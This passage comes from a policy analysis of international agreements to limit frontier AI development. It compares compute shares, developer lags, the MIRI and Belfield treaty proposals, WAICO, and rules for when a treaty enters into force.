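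Part of the reason may be that developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it calls its data imperfect. If all the Chinese lags in the table were twice as long, no Chinese developer would be within six months. Only Moonshot and Alibaba would be within twelve months, making the US-aligned share in that group six of eight, or 75 percent.

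The share of frontier developers based in US-aligned states depends on which skill defines the frontier. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By that measure, the US-aligned share was zero at a cut-off of zero, which counts only the leading developer. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best models in cyberattacks. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. An agreement aimed at one danger should therefore define the frontier by tests of that danger rather than by a general index, which is only a rough substitute.

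Percentage gaps in test scores are even harder to use. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench ranking in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Treaty drafters would need to know how long it takes to gain that 3 percent, which the ranking doesn't measure. Only three of the ranking's top fifteen models were Chinese, so counting models makes China look much weaker than comparing scores does.

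### Models, training runs and compute

Counting models instead of developers favours companies that release many versions. Epoch's index has nine Alibaba models from January to early August 2026 and four from Moonshot, although Moonshot's best model is better than Alibaba's. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), summarising Stanford's *AI Index*, gives totals of 50 American and 30 Chinese models. The American share of the two countries' models is therefore 63 percent, but this count gives a minor release as much weight as a leading one.

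Counting large training runs can miss developers that do well with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over 1 percent of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would include Grok 4 but leave out Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Epoch puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it was the best model in the world when it came out. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is so wide that it is unlikely to be an error.

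Developers can also be weighted by the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the frontier divisions of Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. All Chinese companies together owned 8 or 9 percent, including smuggled chips. The five American developers therefore had about four-fifths of the chips in the two groups combined, or somewhat less if we add the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

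This measure best reflects who could do the most training tomorrow. For the number of separate decisions to race that a treaty must prevent, the best measure is the count at twelve months. An agreement to prevent even one dangerous system needs that count, because a Chinese developer with 1 percent of the world's chips could still build one.

### Binding companies instead of states

Because so few developers are near the frontier, it might be simpler for them to sign an agreement themselves. Companies can agree faster than governments, and a company's promise applies wherever it rents its chips. The table uses the lags from August 2026 to show how far behind the closest non-signatory would be if various groups of developers signed.

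| Companies that sign | Nearest company outside | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moonshot | 4.4 |
| Those two, Google, Meta and xAI | Moonshot | 4.4 |
| Those five, Moonshot and Alibaba | DeepSeek | 7.0 |
| Those seven and DeepSeek | Z.ai | 9.0 |

A freeze by the signatories would hold back the frontier for roughly as long as these gaps, or somewhat longer if outsiders depend on learning from the leaders' newest models. Adding Google, Meta and xAI to an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double the compute it covered but would not lengthen the delay, because Moonshot and Alibaba were ahead of all three.

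American companies also have a reason to limit how far they slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. A company agreement that depends on a comfortable lead may therefore never take effect, even if the lead grows.

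Including Chinese companies in a company agreement would help, but there are many candidates and their ranking changes often. In Epoch's index, the developer of the best Chinese model changed six times between January and July 2026, among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The developer of the best model worldwide changed once, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese government can regulate all the Chinese companies at once, whereas a company agreement would need a new signature each time another one caught up. Chinese companies would also be unlikely to sign without the government's approval.

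Another newcomer, the US company Thinking Machines, was founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It first appeared in Epoch's index in July 2026, already within eleven months of the leader. A national law would apply to a new company like this from its first day, whereas a promise by OpenAI doesn't bind people who leave to start one.

A company that leaves the United States could escape American law but would still be bound by its own promise, if anyone could enforce it. Moving would be difficult at present because the staff and most of the chips are in the United States. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. There were no limits on frontier training in that period, and such limits would give both researchers and companies a new reason to leave.

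Company agreements are weakest on compute, because the five American developers used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 and don't control all the chips that run their models. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may add about a quarter to OpenAI's compute. The developers' share could grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch calculates that if the two had 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

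But an agreement to slow down would probably end that growth, and somebody else would get the chips the signatories gave up. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. If Anthropic gave up the lease to comply with a limit, xAI could use the chips itself or rent them to a company outside the agreement. A state could forbid that and could also inspect the data centre, which a rival company has no right to do. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to restrict their output unless a government grants an exemption. The developers could start an agreement by themselves, but they would soon need governments to extend it to newcomers and to the owners of the chips.

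## Possible coalitions and threshold rules tested against these shares

An agreement on frontier AI could start with the United States and China, with the United States and its allies, with a group of middle powers, or with every country that wants to join. Each coalition would control a different mix of compute, chipmaking and developers, so each suits a different aim.

### Led by the United States and China

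The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation whose staff expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. The ban would also have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

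The draft also prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, as assumed earlier, they would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore take years to break the ban.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. MIRI thinks that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It thinks the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. These guesses are close to the lags in August 2026, when Moonshot was 4.4 months behind the leader and Mistral, the best-placed company outside the two countries, was 17 months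 behind.

A US–China agreement would therefore cover every developer within a year of the frontier. If it applied only to chips located in the two countries, it would miss about 18 percent of the world's compute. In mid-2026 that was 5.6 million H100e, 140 times the 40,000 that could repeat Grok 4's training in a year. Many of these chips belong to American companies, so an agreement that also regulated owners would cover more of them.

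#### Can a halt work without every country?

MIRI's draft states that an effective halt must cover all countries. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement can work even if some countries do not adopt it. The two positions are compatible because the halt would also apply to non-members.

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and would stop non-members from renting chips in members' data centres. They could also ban imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's compute for permitted uses. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, and as a last resort military strikes on its hardware.

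The team concedes that a halt without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. It lists several ways in which outsiders could weaken the agreement:

- Researchers could move to a country without limits, and even a few could make a large difference because so few people can advance frontier AI.
- Companies there could undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring, which would give companies in other countries a reason to lobby against joining.
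- Members could secretly move forbidden research to a non-member's territory.
- Better algorithms developed outside could make smaller clusters dangerous.

MIRI's draft cites North Korea and Iran to show how governments can respond when a country seeks a dangerous technology. But the draft acknowledges that severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and one such failure could defeat an agreement against superintelligence.

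Enforcement also depends on finding the outsider's data centre in time. MIRI expects satellites to spot sites with more than 10,000 H100e by their size, heat and power supply. A slightly smaller site would take about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but only three days to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. So a coalition would probably notice an outsider trying to match today's frontier from scratch, but it could easily miss one whose training run went just over the limit. How much that matters depends on how far the limit is below the amount of training compute that would actually be dangerous.

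The burden of membership would be heaviest at the start, when a few members would have to share the work of monitoring many outsiders. The team thinks this would deter small countries in particular. It expects the United States and China to do most of the early monitoring. If they did, joining would become more attractive as the coalition grew, as in the tipping models.

Before leaving, a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This protects the remaining members, but it also means that a government that isn't sure it will want to stay has more to lose by joining.

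The draft has no article on entry into force, although it schedules a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect. Its council can't function as planned without both the United States and China, so the obvious rule would require both to ratify. That would give each a veto over the start of the treaty as well as its later decisions.

### Led by the United States and its allies

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a narrower coalition in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that states apply them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that passed the agency's checks.

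Belfield sees advantages in including China in the agency, because no major developer could then undercut the others on safety. But he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, given the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage.

The Secure Chips Agreement would need only five suppliers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each item covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He expects other states to join because they want chips and don't want a less careful country to become a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

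This proposal can work with fewer members than MIRI's because it has a milder aim. States that follow the safeguards can keep training frontier models, and those that refuse fall behind as their chips age. Belfield argues that outsiders can't avoid this by stockpiling, since a company needs each new generation of chips to stay competitive. That is true while members keep buying better chips, but if they capped their own training, old chips would remain competitive for much longer. Outsiders can also stockpile components, as Huawei's use of memory bought in 2024 shows.

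Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chipmaking, and that countries might resent being told which technologies they can have. He expects China to see the agreement as hostile, but points out that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would offer it a way to get them.

His judgement that smuggling is insignificant now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips made up nearly two-fifths of the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

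### Middle powers and open membership

Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a plan for a coalition of middle powers, meaning sizeable states other than the United States and China. Such a coalition couldn't slow frontier AI development by restraining its own companies, because all the countries outside the United States and China together host about 18 percent of the world's compute, and none has a developer within a year of the leader.

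Middle powers' main strength is in chipmaking. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted together, they could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips to the United States and China, and demand that the two negotiate limits before supply resumed. But this threat would be hard to believe, because the four would lose their largest customers and Taiwan also depends on American protection. American companies could meanwhile keep training models on the chips they already have, over two-thirds of the world's stock. Middle powers could more realistically set conditions for joining someone else's coalition, since both MIRI's and Belfield's proposals need the chipmakers.

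The case for a coalition open to every country is partly about fairness. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The case is also practical, because any state with enough chips could eventually endanger the rest.

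China has started an organisation with this broader appeal. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi presented it as a response to the needs of the Global South.

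The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua also names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Neither report gives the number of ratifications that WAICO needs. A simple count of ratifications would be enough for an organisation that promotes cooperation, because no member would be giving up a capability that its rivals kept.

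A treaty with limits based on WAICO would cover a larger share of developers than of compute. Without the United States, it couldn't cover more than 28 percent of the world's compute, and would probably cover much less. China alone had four of the ten developers within a year of the frontier in August 2026. WAICO's stated aims do not include a cap on training, so its present coverage for this purpose is zero. The American-led San Francisco Declaration's coverage is also zero.

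None of the WAICO signatories named by Xinhua or The Straits Times signed the San Francisco Declaration. American policy, such as the MATCH Act's pressure on toolmaking states, may push countries further towards one group or the other. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding signatories of WAICO, need licences under the November 2026 export rule, but probably not because of their membership, since Singapore needs them too.

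### Would an allied coalition be enough?

If US-aligned states could make an agreement work by themselves, they wouldn't have to negotiate one with China. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. US-aligned states hold most of the world's AI compute.
2. They control the supply of new chips.
3. Outsiders therefore can't reach a dangerous capability in time.
4. The members will accept limits on their own AI development.

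#### Compute and chips

The first premise is true on every available measure, even for the United States alone. But the share left outside is still a lot of compute. China's 10 percent was about 3.1 million H100e in mid-2026.

The second is mostly true if "US-aligned" includes Taiwan and the Netherlands. But Chinese companies also get chips from the coalition's own supply chain. Before the new American rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027 and get another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

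If the coalition closed both routes completely, China would still have about 60 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Based on the same institute's estimate of how much extra compute lengthens a lead, this would put the coalition about two and a half months further ahead. That would help a coalition that wants to stay ahead, but it would not let members stop AI development for long.

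#### Time

Whether outsiders can reach a dangerous capability in time depends mainly on how much compute the capability requires. The table shows how long a training run would take on the 3.1 million H100e that were in China in mid-2026, assuming the same speed as before.

| Training compute of the dangerous system | All of China's chips | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4) | 5 days | 47 days |
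| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 47 days | 1.3 years |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 years | 13 years |

If the danger begins anywhere near current models, the third premise is false. If it begins at a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the premise might hold for a year or more, and longer if China did not concentrate its chips. The longest times in the table are overestimates, because China would add chips and improve its methods in the meantime.

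China also starts close to the frontier, so a halt by US-aligned developers alone would gain the coalition months, not years.

#### Whether Washington would accept limits

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because the American position is inconsistent. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he told reporters that he and President Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but adds that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

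At the same briefing, Trump said he would keep pushing for more data centres in the United States, although midterm voters from both parties had opposed unrestricted growth. He also promised to penalise American companies that try to build them abroad. This policy would raise the American share of the world's compute but make it harder to attract partners, since several governments have joined American initiatives partly because they hope to host or buy more chips.

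Trump has announced nothing that commits the United States to limit its own training runs. He has at least been willing to discuss guardrails with China, but a treaty among allies would restrain American companies and leave their nearest foreign rivals free. The fourth premise depends on the third because Washington has little reason to accept limits that don't bind China unless it believes China can't catch up in time.

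An allied coalition looks adequate for setting common standards among its members and for preserving their lead as long as they keep building. It could slow frontier AI development for only a few months. It can't prevent a dangerous system from being built anywhere in the world unless that system takes far more compute than current models or the coalition's members are prepared to use force against a nuclear-armed power.

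### What the November talks produced

In September, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

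The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

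The two governments have done little compared with the steps in MIRI's hypothetical path to a treaty. In the first stage of that path, the two presidents declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and begin to track chips. In the second, officials set up secure lines of communication, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. Negotiations on a ban begin only in the third. By November 2026 the two governments had a dialogue, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they had not announced any exchange of information about data centres or training runs.

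Chip controls make further progress harder. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the new American rule on remote access took effect the day the two presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the presidents' earlier understandings and threatened countermeasures. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks the talks served China's goal of prolonging discussion without settling anything.

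The dispute also gives Washington something to offer, because China wants access to chips. MIRI and Belfield propose giving China access only if it accepts inspections. But Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

### Applying treaty rules to AI

The Montreal Protocol's rule of eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption worked partly because no single country could meet the share alone. If an AI treaty copied this rule and measured compute by location, the United States would meet the share alone, with 72 percent of the world's compute. The treaty would enter into force once the United States and any ten other states had ratified it, even if those ten had hardly any chips.

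Without the United States, all other countries together have 28 percent, so any threshold above that makes American ratification indispensable. China becomes indispensable only if the threshold is above 90 percent. These figures change with the method of counting:

| How the treaty assigns compute | Needs the United States above | Needs China above |
|---|---|---|
| By location, from chip imports | 28% | 90% |
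| By location, from known clusters | 25% | 85% |
| By owner, including smuggled chips | 26% or less | 91 to 92% |
| By user, including chips rented abroad | – | About 86% |

With a threshold of 88 percent, China could block the treaty if the drafters counted compute by user, but not if they used import figures. Negotiators would therefore be deciding whether China gets a veto when they chose how to count compute.

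A very high threshold also gives states other than the United States and China a veto that the drafters may not want them to have. At 91 percent, any group with more than 9 percent of the world's compute could block the treaty. The United States and China have 82 percent between them, so even if both ratified, the treaty would still need states with another 9 percent, which is half of what the remaining countries have.

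A more targeted formula would require the United States by name, plus states with two-thirds of the compute in the rest of the world. By the import estimate, China has about 36 percent of the compute outside the United States, just above the one-third needed to block, so the treaty could not enter into force without China even though the rule doesn't name it. But if China's share of the world total were 9 percent instead of 10, the treaty could enter into force without it.

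#### A named list

Naming the states is simpler if the drafters know which ones the treaty can't work without. For MIRI's coalition, the rule could follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty and require the United States, China and, say, 20 other states. For Belfield's chip agreement, it could name the five suppliers.

Naming the states that must join makes it obvious that any of them can block the agreement by holding out, and it can offend those on the list, as happened with the test-ban treaty. A share rule gives a state with nearly three-quarters of the total the same veto, but less openly. The length of the list matters more than the choice between naming states and using shares, because each added name makes entry into force less likely.

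#### A two-sided test

The Hong Kong convention on ship recycling needed both shipowning and recycling states to enter into force. A similar treaty on AI could require states that together hold two-thirds of the world's compute and two-thirds of its leading chip fabrication. This would help a coalition that wants to penalise outsiders, because the treaty couldn't enter into force until its members could cut off the supply of new chips.

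Chipmaking is so concentrated, though, that the second test would in effect require Taiwan to join, which it could do only through a special category of member. A test based on EUV machines would instead give the Netherlands a veto. Each production stage added to the test would probably make another state indispensable.

| Rule | Who could bring the treaty into force | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
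| 11 states with two-thirds of compute | The United States and any ten others | United States |
| 11 states with 91% of compute | The United States, China and others with half of the remaining compute | United States, China |
| The United States, plus two-thirds of compute elsewhere | The United States, China and others with about half of the remaining compute | United States, and China by a narrow margin |
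| The United States, China and 20 others | Those two and any 20 | United States, China |
| 11 members with two-thirds of compute and of leading chip fabrication | The United States, Taiwan and any nine others | United States, Taiwan |

Based on the table, which uses the import estimates, a named list seems to suit a US–China treaty best, because the other rules that require China also depend on uncertain figures. For an allied treaty, the two-sided test is closest to what the coalition needs, but naming the chipmakers would achieve the same result with less measurement.

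#### Limits that start later

None of these rules ensures that the treaty will be effective once it enters into force. The drafters could write the effectiveness threshold into the text, so that the treaty binds nobody until capacity outside it falls below 40,000 H100e. But then any state with one large data centre could block the treaty by staying out. This would repeat the test ban's mistake with even more potential hold-outs.

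Introducing the obligations in two stages would reduce this problem. Once the United States, China and a modest number of other states had ratified, members would have to declare their chips, admit inspectors and restrict exports to non-members. The caps on training would start only when non-members' capacity had fallen to an agreed number of H100e. A hold-out could still delay the caps, but by then the members would be organised and would control its chip supply. The treaty could also count a non-member's chips as covered if it accepted inspections, which would help with Taiwan too. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted non-parties that obeyed its limits.

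Developers could keep training larger models while the caps are delayed. If the danger is close, the United States and China might prefer to cap their own training immediately and accept the risk from outsiders.

### Who certifies the figures

If the rule is a count of states or a named list of them, the depositary only has to track ratifications. A rule based on compute also requires someone to determine how much each state has, and no international body publishes official figures. Epoch AI has the best estimates, but governments are unlikely to let a private organisation decide when a treaty binds them, particularly when two of Epoch's methods put China's share at 10 and 15 percent.

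The climate treaties used emissions figures that governments had reported themselves. That would be riskier for AI, because a state could exaggerate its compute to gain a veto or hide some of it to avoid inspections.

Sales records would be harder to falsify. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips that could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would cover most of the world's compute, but Huawei isn't among the six, so the registry would miss most of the chips that China makes. Under MIRI's proposal, records would also come from Huawei and server makers, and inspectors could compare samples of them with what they find in data centres. Even this would not reveal where smuggled chips had gone.

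A treaty's inspectorate normally starts work after the treaty enters into force, but the figures have to be ready before then. Signatories could solve this by setting up a preparatory organisation, as the test ban's signatories did, but they would have to do it quickly. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about 13 years after it was founded.

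The drafters must also decide how often to update the base. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, year-old figures leave out about 60 percent of the chips in use, and three-month-old figures leave out about 20 percent. National shares change more slowly than the total, so annual updates would probably be enough for deciding whose ratification counts. The treaty could also fix the shares for a year at a time and require the next set to be published before any state had to decide whether to ratify, so that no state would gain or lose a veto through a late revision.

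Estimates of outside capacity need more frequent updates, since a single new data centre can exceed a limit of 40,000 H100e. The limit must also fall as training methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the compute limits immediately in urgent cases. The change lasts 30 days unless the executive council approves it for longer, so the United States and China could each block an extension.
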